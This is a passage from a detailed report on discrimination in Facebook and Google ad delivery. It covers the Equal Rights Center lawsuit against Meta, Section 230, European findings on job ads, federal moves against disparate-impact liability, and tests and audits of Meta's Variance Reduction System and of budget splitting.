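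On the deception claim, Meta said that the Center had not identified any misleading statements. Williams listed three, including Meta's promise to match ads to people by relevance. Meta had also argued that the statements were not misleading as a matter of law. Her answer to this was weaker, because she relied on the rule that a plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled, which doesn't settle whether a statement could mislead.

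Supporters have overstated the order. Brody accurately writes that the court "characterized ERC's allegations as 'archetypal' discrimination claims", but a summary above the article says the court held that Meta's conduct was "archetypal" discrimination. Judge Williams used the word only to describe the form of the allegation.

The judge gave Meta until 14 August 2025 to answer the complaint. Brody described the case as pending that November, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, marks it as ongoing. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Holding Meta Accountable for Racially Discriminatory Advertising practices* lists setting a legal precedent as one of the case's aims. Setting one would take a ruling on appeal, because a trial judge's order doesn't bind other courts.

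### Whose conduct is ad delivery?

Meta's last argument rested on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can usually sue the user but not Meta. The law also overrides inconsistent state and local laws.

American courts often apply three conditions for this protection. The defendant must run an online service, the plaintiff must be trying to hold it responsible as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from someone else. Meta runs an online service and the colleges supplied the ads, so Meta argued that the Center wanted to make it liable for publishing other people's content.

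Williams disagreed, following an earlier D.C. ruling that Section 230 applies only when the harm arises from particular third-party content. The Center objected to Meta's own steering of ads by race, and would have objected even if every ad were truthful and lawful. Meta could not have steered the ads if the colleges had not supplied them, but she agreed with the earlier judge that this kind of connection does not trigger the protection.

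If a landlord's housing ad said "no children", Meta could invoke Section 230 because the unlawful words would be the landlord's. But if Meta's software withheld an unobjectionable ad from parents, there would be no unlawful words to attribute to anyone.

The opposing view is that deciding who sees what is part of publishing. A newspaper editor chooses which ads go in the sports pages, and a feed that arranges posts for each reader does something similar. If courts accept this view, Section 230 could protect almost any delivery decision about someone else's ad.

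The college case also fits the judge's reasoning less neatly than the order suggests. One harm the Center alleges, that for-profit colleges charge more for a worse education, depends partly on what the ads promote. The other, that Black users miss ads for public universities, fits better because it does not depend on harmful content.

Higher courts are still working out how far Section 230 protects platforms. *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* (Forster, Parker and colleagues, 2026) discusses *Doe v. Meta*, a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court followed existing law, but some judges wrote separately to argue for less protection when algorithms recommend content. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in a case about Instagram features that allegedly encourage children to use the app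 compulsively, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). That case was about the app's design, so it supports the Center only by analogy.

In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on 10 August, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of a lower court's refusal to apply Section 230 to several claims. The judges said the law "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit" (quoted in MLex, 2026). In the Ninth Circuit, a platform that loses this argument early must generally continue with the case and appeal at the end. By then the plaintiffs may have obtained internal documents about how its systems work. The ruling doesn't bind the D.C. courts.

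### Findings on job ads in Europe

European complainants don't face Section 230, and two have obtained an official conclusion that Facebook's delivery of job ads was discriminatory, which no American plaintiff has done.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Facebook users in the Netherlands. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October. Both complaints used tests by the campaign group Global Witness, in which Facebook showed ads for jobs associated with one sex mostly to people of that sex.

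Both bodies treated this as indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, so they did not need to show that Meta meant to favour men or women. Their decisions carry more weight than an allegation or a court's refusal to dismiss a case, because each body considered whether the law had been broken. But they are not court judgments, and Meta is not legally bound to follow them.

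### People who resemble a protected group

European law may still leave some people unprotected. *Algorithmic bias within online behavioural advertising means public could be missing out* (Wachter, 2019) examines "affinity profiling", which groups people by inferred interests and habits rather than by known personal traits. Facebook's ethnic categories worked this way. A company can defend such a category by arguing that an interest in Black culture is not the same as being Black.

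Suppose an employer withholds a job ad from 1,000 people whose activity suggests an interest in Black culture, and 700 of them are Black. The 700 may have a claim for indirect discrimination, because a rule that looks neutral has disadvantaged their group much more than others. The other 300 were denied the ad for the same reason, but they may have no claim because they are not Black.

Wachter proposes applying the existing legal idea of discrimination by association. It protects someone who is treated significantly worse because of an assumed connection with a protected group, whether or not they belong to it. All 1,000 people could then complain. A man whom an advertiser had wrongly classified as a woman would also be protected. A gay user who missed a job ad because of an interest in LGBTQ causes could complain without having to reveal his sexuality.

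The D.C. Human Rights Act forbids discrimination by "actual or perceived" race, which would protect a white user whom Meta took to be Black. It is less clear whether the Act would protect a white user whom Meta correctly took to be white and interested in Black culture.

Discrimination by association would give more people the right to complain, but they would still have to find out that they had not been shown an ad. Wachter therefore suggests that companies periodically test their systems for bias, and that outsiders look for it through "ethical hacking".

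### Federal agencies turn against disparate impact

In the United States, disparate impact is a more practical legal theory than disparate treatment for outsiders challenging ad delivery, because they can start from who saw the ads. To prove disparate treatment, they would have to show that Meta's models rely on race or sex, and they can't see inside the models. Since 2025, however, the federal government has been trying to stop using disparate impact.

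In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281. It directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they can, on the ground that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes", as Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) quotes it. Several agencies have acted on it:

| Date | Agency | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
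| 9 December 2025 | Justice Department | Removes disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money | Final |
| 14 January 2026 | HUD | Would remove its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act | Proposed |
| Later in 2026 | HUD | Would remove disparate impact from its own Title VI rules | Proposed |

The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports the first of these changes and HUD's withdrawal of existing guidance. The first change has little direct bearing on Meta unless Meta receives federal funds. The housing proposal matters more because the 2022 settlement arose from a HUD charge under the Fair Housing Act.

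HUD (2026) opened that proposal to public comment until 13 February. Its main reasons are that the existing rules created legal tests that the Act does not spell out, and that they presumed unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes varied between protected groups, even if nobody had intended to discriminate. HUD wants to leave the question to the courts. When it published its further plan for Title VI, HUD still described the January rule as a proposal.

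The argument about who should interpret the Act is reasonable, but the claim about a presumption is harder to accept. Under the test HUD adopted in 2013, a plaintiff must first prove that a particular practice causes the disparity. The defendant can then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose. If it does, the plaintiff must show that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

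Under this test, a measured skew in who sees a housing ad would not be enough to decide a case. A court would also have to consider whether Meta's delivery system caused the skew, whether predicting clicks was necessary to the business, and whether Meta had a fairer alternative. Meta already runs VRS, which would make it harder for the company to argue that it had none.

Supporters of the change also worry that companies will manage their numbers by race to avoid lawsuits. They can point to VRS, which adjusts delivery using estimates of race. The slogan about opportunity and outcomes is less helpful to them here, because hearing about a flat is an opportunity that comes well before the outcome of getting one.

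Lehman (2026) opposes HUD's proposal in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, arguing that disparate impact has long been an important tool against housing discrimination and that courts would have to decide claims without HUD's framework. People could still bring these claims, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, as the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC) explains, and an agency can't overrule the Court. For jobs, Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

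More immediately, a HUD that rejects disparate impact is unlikely to use it to bring another charge like the one in 2019. Private organisations could still sue, but they would have to pay for the case and would lack the government's power to investigate.

In October 2026 a civil-rights group filed the second lawsuit against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau over its recent rollback of protections against lending discrimination, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

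On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general stated in guidance that federal and state civil-rights protections remain enforceable and that their offices will continue to enforce them. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), the guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare.

Brody recommends that states also use consumer-protection law, as the Equal Rights Center did. The legal test for an unfair trade practice differs from the test for disparate impact, so such a claim could succeed even if courts narrowed disparate-impact claims. The approach has old precedents, including a 1968 Federal Trade Commission finding that landlords had deceived the public by advertising flats without disclosing that they would not rent to Black tenants.

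Brody also draws on railway cases to answer the defence that ad delivery follows user demand. In 1950 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a railway could limit Black passengers' access to its dining cars because few of them wanted to eat there. Serving Black passengers on average did not help the passenger who was refused a seat. By the same reasoning, Meta could not withhold a public university's ad from a Black user because other Black users seldom clicked on such ads.

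The comparison is imperfect because the railway turned away passengers who had asked for a seat, while a Facebook user has not asked for any particular ad, and Meta can't show every ad to everyone. A court would have to decide whether a user who misses an ad because it lost an auction, due to a prediction about the user's group, is enough like a passenger who was refused a seat.

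## What tests of remedies inside the ad system found

The 2019 settlement stopped recruiters from telling Facebook to show a job ad only to men, but Facebook's delivery software could still show it mostly to men. When AlgorithmWatch advertised truck-driving jobs in Germany, the ad reached 4,864 men and 386 women. In *Don't count on Meta's new AI system to solve discriminatory ads*, Albert attributes this to predictions about who would click. Meta (2023) acknowledged that even without targeting by gender, age or ZIP code, people's interests and activity could affect which demographic groups see an ad.

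A remedy therefore has to act on delivery too, and researchers have tested two that do. VRS, which Meta built under its 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, changes an ad's bids while it runs. Budget splitting gives each group a separate campaign with its own share of the budget.

### How VRS rebalances an audience

VRS starts with the people who could have seen the ad. For each group, it calculates an eligible ratio:

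**Eligible ratio = impressions of all ads on the group's eligible members in the past 30 days ÷ impressions of all ads on everyone eligible**

Once the ad is running, VRS also calculates a delivery ratio:

**Delivery ratio = impressions of this ad on the group ÷ all impressions of this ad**

The variance is half the sum of the gaps between the two:

**Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|**

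Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1, so 10% of the impressions would have to go to men instead of women to match the eligible audience.

The eligible ratio is a group's share of the ads seen by eligible users, which can differ from its share of those users. If 1,000 eligible men see 100 ads each in a month and 1,000 eligible women see 150 each, the women's eligible ratio is 60%, although they are half of the eligible users.

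Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why they and Meta's other engineers chose this baseline: Meta already restricts targeting for these ads, its ranking software does not affect who is eligible, and the ad still goes to people the advertiser can serve. They add that matching the baseline can count as statistical parity or equality of opportunity, depending on whether everyone targeted is qualified to receive the ad. For the warehouse ad, which is open to all adults in a wide area, matching the baseline is much closer to statistical parity.

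The baseline itself can also be skewed. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a rules page for housing, job and financial ads (updated May 2026), describes how to check whether a customer list is eligible for these ads. If an employer used an eligible list that was 80% male, VRS would count an 80% male audience as balanced.

VRS measures the delivery ratio by counting impressions in batches. It uses the gender that people gave Meta, but it has to estimate their race from their surname and postcode, using BISG. It then adds random noise to the totals to make it harder to learn about an individual from them.

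When an ad slot next opens for an eligible person, a model either raises the job ad's bid or leaves it alone. One version can also lower the bid. The auction then runs as usual. The model receives information on which groups have had too few impressions so far, along with an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user. It doesn't receive the user's gender or race. During training, the model is rewarded when impressions go to groups that had too few and penalised when they go to groups that had too many.

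In the earlier warehouse example, raising the recruiter's bid for women by 6% was enough for the job ad to reach them. The model can favour women this way only if their embeddings tend to differ from men's, so it relies on proxies for gender even though it has no gender label.

### What the targets allow

The settlement required Meta to keep variance within 10%, and within 5%, for minimum shares of its housing ads. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) compares these targets with Meta's results for May to August 2024:

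| Variance | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets, but an ad can meet the 10% threshold and still have a large skew. If the eligible audience is half male, an ad shown 60% to men and 40% to women meets the threshold, even though women see it two-thirds as often as men. That ratio is well below the 80% that federal agencies use as a warning sign in hiring.

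The threshold protects small groups even less. If Black users make up 12% of the eligible audience, they could receive 2% of an ad's impressions and the variance would still be only 10%.

VRS also checks race and gender separately. Suppose the eligible audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. If half of the impressions go to Black men and half to white women, both variances are zero, yet no Black woman has seen the ad. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) lists such combinations among the gaps in VRS, along with traits such as disability and national origin. Ebadolahi wants platforms to protect all these groups and to cover ads for education, insurance and health care.

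### The same ads with and without VRS

Declaring an ad as housing switches VRS on, and Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads, so researchers couldn't run a housing ad without VRS unless they broke the rules. Imana and colleagues instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran two versions of each ad and declared only one of them as housing.

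Each version ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Each audience was a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers tested each of six ads on three audiences, for both gender and race, which made 36 pairs.

Without VRS, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 race tests. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 gender tests without VRS, so the study provides much less evidence about how well VRS corrects a gender skew.

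Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the VRS ads, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This method is partly circular, because the ads' audiences tend to be close to their own average. But the accounts that Meta matched to the uploaded lists were about 43% Black and 45% male, which supports the estimate.

The researchers also ran the two versions on separate audiences so the ads wouldn't compete with each other. Other advertisers may have competed more strongly for one audience than the other, but the results were consistent across repeated tests, which makes this explanation less likely.

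VRS reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost per person by 12.02%. These findings are nearly the same, since reaching 9.82% fewer people on the same budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. In the warehouse example, reaching a woman costs 19 cents and reaching a man costs 15 cents, so correcting the skew uses up the budget sooner.

For the hair product, Imana and colleagues also looked at each group separately. As they expected, VRS reduced the number of Black users and women who saw the ad. But in four of the six tests, fewer people in both groups saw it, which is leveling down. In a fifth test, one group's loss was much larger than the other's gain. A later correction to the figures for men did not change the researchers' conclusions. Missing a hair ad does little harm, but if VRS had the same effect on a housing ad, fewer people in both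 groups would hear about the home.

### Weaker results for job and credit ads

VRS could help Ann only if it worked for job ads, which Meta added voluntarily after the settlement. Imana and colleagues tested this by declaring the hair ad as employment or credit, again on three audiences:

| How they declared the ad | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| No special category, so no VRS | 60–65% |
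| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Declaring the ad as employment or credit shifted its audience only slightly towards the housing result, and the variance stayed above 10%. Meta may have set looser limits for these ads or applied VRS to fewer of them. The settlement sets targets only for housing ads, and Imana and colleagues want Meta to publish the targets it uses for employment and credit ads.

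This test shows that the housing results may not apply to job ads, but it used a single ad, so it doesn't establish how VRS affects job ads in general.

### How Meta could meet the targets without reaching more people

Imana and colleagues also looked for ways that Meta could comply with the settlement while doing little for the people who miss an ad. One way is to count impressions instead of people. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women receive equal numbers of impressions, so the variance is zero when the eligible audience is half men and half women. The researchers want regulators to measure reach, which is the number of different people who see an ad.

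Meta could also exempt its largest campaigns. The settlement gives an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million, and it lets 19% of ads with over 1,000 impressions have a racial variance above 10%. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues took nearly 33,000 American political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. Exempting 19% of the ads at random left out 19% of the impressions, but exempting the largest 19% left out 79%.

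They have no evidence that Meta chose ads in this way, and housing campaigns may vary less in size than political ones. A regulator could close the loophole by setting separate targets for small and large campaigns.

The targets also allow leveling down, since they don't require the total number of impressions to stay the same. Imana and colleagues recommend a minimum, similar to the rule that prevented leveling down in Baumann's simulations.

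### A separate budget for each group

Imana and colleagues compared VRS with a simple budget split to find out whether a fairer audience has to cost so much. They divided $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They then spent another $20 running the same ad with VRS to all four groups together. They made 36 such comparisons, using the same six ads.

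In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Much of the extra cost of VRS therefore comes from the way Meta built it. The study doesn't identify which part of the design is responsible. One possibility is that a separate campaign can look from the start for the people in its group who are cheapest to reach, while VRS corrects the audience during the campaign using noisy totals.

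Equal budgets can reach unequal audiences. In the warehouse example, $150 would reach 1,000 men at 15 cents each but about 790 women at 19 cents each. The recruiter would have to spend more to reach as many women as men.

### A state agency on Google Search

Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting in a real campaign, the state agency's Google ads for people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally.

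Google labels users as male, female or unknown, so campaigns aimed only at men and women leave out users labelled unknown. Corpus and Koenecke cite research suggesting that these users are more likely to have low incomes or to be non-binary, which makes excluding them a particular problem for a public agency. Advertisers can't target unknown users alone, but they can target them together with men or women.

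The researchers used this to set up two pairs of campaigns, which they alternated for six weeks in January and February 2025. In the first pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men plus users of unknown gender. In the second, one targeted men and the other targeted women plus users of unknown gender. They split the money equally between the campaigns for women and those for men.

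The table shows men's share of impressions and spending in the campaign that aimed for clicks, counting only users with a known gender:

| Targeting | Men's share of impressions | 99% interval for impressions | Men's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.550 | 0.548–0.554 | 0.563 |
| One gender at a time | 0.522 | 0.510–0.534 | 0.499 |
| One gender plus unknown users | 0.547 | 0.533–0.561 | 0.532 |

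The single-gender campaigns removed more than half of the skew. Adding unknown users removed almost none, and the interval for that version includes the original figure. Corpus and Koenecke estimate that at the scale of the original campaign, the single-gender version would show the ad to over 4,000 more women and the version with unknown users to about 400 more. Including unknown users therefore had nearly the same result in this campaign as leaving the skew alone, though they describe it as a middle ground between doing that and excluding people.

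In the campaign that aimed for useful actions on the website, however, the split into single-gender campaigns replaced a small skew towards women with a larger one towards men. Men's share rose from 0.486 to 0.526 (99% interval 0.508–0.543). With unknown users included, it was 0.494 (0.478–0.511), which is consistent with an equal audience.

The agency spent almost exactly the same amount on each gender in the single-gender campaigns that aimed for clicks, but men received more impressions. Based on the shares in the table, an impression on a woman cost about 10% more than one on a man. With unknown users included, the difference was about 6%. The agency would have had to spend about 52% of its budget on women to get equal impressions at the single-gender prices. Corpus and Koenecke therefore advise advertisers to keep adjusting their budgets as prices change.

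The average cost of 1,000 impressions was lowest when the agency targeted everyone together, higher in the unknown-user version, and highest when it targeted one gender at a time. But Google charges for clicks, so 1,000 impressions also cost more when more viewers click, and the agency would welcome the extra clicks.

These comparisons are less reliable than a paired test because the original campaigns ran for 31 weeks from April to November 2024, and the split ones ran the following winter. Some of the differences could be due to the season, rival advertisers or Google still learning how to deliver the new campaigns. The results also don't show how many users of unknown gender were women. In most of the possibilities Corpus and Koenecke simulated, the version that included these users came closer to an equal audience than the original campaign did.

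### Cheaper than VRS, dearer than no remedy

The two studies compared the cost of budget splitting with different alternatives. Imana and colleagues found that it cost less than VRS on Meta's platforms. On Google Search, Corpus and Koenecke found that it cost more than leaving the skew uncorrected. Both findings can be true if reaching a fairer audience generally costs more and VRS is an inefficient way to do it.

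Imana and colleagues compared VRS with no remedy and with splitting, but did not compare splitting directly with no remedy. Meta advertisers may pay a smaller premium for splitting than Google advertisers do, or none. The studies also measured cost differently, per person reached on Meta and per 1,000 impressions on Google.

### Who pays, and who may split a budget

Under VRS, the advertiser pays for the correction without knowing it, because Meta doesn't report how VRS changed the bids or what that cost. An advertiser that splits its own budget can at least see what the split costs. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could share the cost by changing how it calculates an ad's total value or the price of a slot. Ebadolahi wants platforms to tell advertisers how much compliance raises their costs and to keep any increase as small as possible.

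The recruiter in Columbus can't split the warehouse budget by gender, because Meta requires housing, job and financial ads to be open to all genders. It also forbids bid multipliers, which let advertisers bid more for some people than for others. These rules cover the United States, Canada and Europe. The state agency could split its budget because it was advertising public services for businesses, not housing or jobs.

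Meta could let recruiters choose equal budgets for men and women without letting them target only one group. It could also split the budgets for them, as Imana and colleagues propose. They don't expect this to take much new engineering, because Meta already has automated tools that divide an advertiser's budget among campaigns.

Even if Meta allowed it, splitting a job ad's budget by race or sex could raise a legal problem, because a protected trait would determine which campaign a person can see. That looks like disparate treatment, even if the aim is an equal audience. Ebadolahi warns that a platform may break the law when it directs an opportunity ad towards or away from people because of a protected status or a proxy for one. A platform could answer that every group gets a campaign and nobody is excluded. The lawsuits against Meta have not settled this question, and VRS also adjusts delivery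 to change the racial make-up of an audience.

Splitting also becomes impractical with many groups. Two genders, four racial groups and six age brackets would require 48 campaigns, and a $20 budget would leave each with about 42 cents.

Other platform rules can make a group harder to reach. Google gives advertising grants to nonprofits but caps their bids at $2 per click. Corpus and Koenecke think this could skew a nonprofit's ads towards men if women cost more to reach, and they want Google to remove the cap.

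They also advise public agencies to consider whether online ads are worth the money. In one case they cite, Georgia spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on Google and Meta ads for a health insurance programme and missed its enrolment target. Outside evaluators recommended working with libraries and religious organisations instead.

### Checking for fairness without recording race

VRS has to estimate people's race to tell whether an ad reaches racial groups equally, and this can conflict with their privacy. Meta tries to limit the intrusion by using totals. According to Guidehouse, Meta doesn't store stated or estimated race in its user database.

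The noise that Meta adds to the totals makes the fairness measure less exact. For example, if only a few Hispanic users have seen an ad, the noise could turn their count negative, and Meta records it as zero. Guidehouse found that this can reduce the variance of ads with few impressions and so make Meta's results look slightly better. It considered the method reasonable and concluded that Meta had still met its targets.

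Imana and colleagues question whether the noise is necessary, because anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate of race. But the noise also helps hide whether that person saw a particular ad, which is not public. Their stronger objection is that Meta could blame the noise if an outside test disagreed with its figures.

They also say that Meta did not tell the reviewer how much noise it added. But Guidehouse writes that Meta's agreement with the Justice Department defines the settings. Meta's published account of VRS doesn't give them, so other researchers can't work out how large the errors might be.

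When Meta calculates gender variance, it leaves out impressions on people whose gender it doesn't know. Someone who withholds their gender therefore gains some privacy, but VRS doesn't count whether people like them see housing ads. Meta also leaves some people out of the racial figures, either because it doesn't know their postcode or because too few people live there for a reliable estimate.

Budget splitting needs more personal information than VRS. VRS can estimate race in batches after people have seen an ad, but a platform that splits a budget has to assign each person to a group beforehand. Corpus and Koenecke acknowledge that such labels reduce people's control over how a platform classifies them. Google lets users see and change the gender it has inferred, and the researchers suggest testing whether people can find and use this option.

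Estimating race from surnames and postcodes also depends on detailed census data. Muhammad Ali told Albert that India has no dataset for estimating caste from surnames, so Meta would need new data and a different system there.

### What the outside reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as its reviewer and paid for its work, with the Justice Department's consent. The Justice Department said the court would settle any dispute over what information Meta had to provide.

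Guidehouse recalculated Meta's results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's for all eight targets. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the totals were accurate.

Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on invented data, because it didn't have detailed records of the real ads. It found that Meta sampled eligible users fairly, and that the results changed with the probability Meta required before assigning someone a race. These checks are useful, but Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and received no data on cost, so it could not have discovered that VRS made ads more expensive.

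Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Albert that the first review also left out important figures, such as how many ads had a very large number of impressions. He thought Guidehouse should at least have stated how many impressions it couldn't assess. In its fifth review, Guidehouse examined the impressions that Meta had omitted and calculated that they were too few to change the result.

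Imana and colleagues want future reviewers to run paired ads and to check whether the ads that miss the targets are mostly large. They also suggest giving auditors access to the outputs of the models that calculate an ad's total value, with safeguards for users' privacy. An auditor could then see whether the warehouse ad missed women because of low predictions or high rival bids, two causes that outside experiments can't fully separate.

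Even advertisers can have trouble getting data about their own ads. The state agency's marketing contractor owned the records of its Google campaigns and kept no documentation, so the agency had to request data case by case. It has since decided what data it will require from future contractors.

Albert argues that reviewers paid by the platform have a conflict of interest, and wants independent researchers to be able to test platforms using accounts that impersonate regular users and data donated by real users. Meta has shut down such projects in the past.

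### Does VRS still run?

It is unclear whether Meta still uses VRS. The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and the Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no review after December 2024. VRS doesn't appear in Meta's May 2026 rules for housing, job and financial ads, but those rules are instructions for advertisers, who never had to operate it. Meta extended VRS to job and credit ads without a court order, so it may also have kept the system for housing ads.

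Meta has said little in response to criticism. When Albert asked Meta about the gaps in the first review, it only pointed to what it had already published, and Guidehouse declined to comment. Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to Imana and colleagues' findings about higher costs and weaker results for job ads.

Researchers can repeat the paired test without Meta's cooperation to check whether declaring an ad as housing still changes its audience. The test cost Imana and colleagues $40 per pair of ads.
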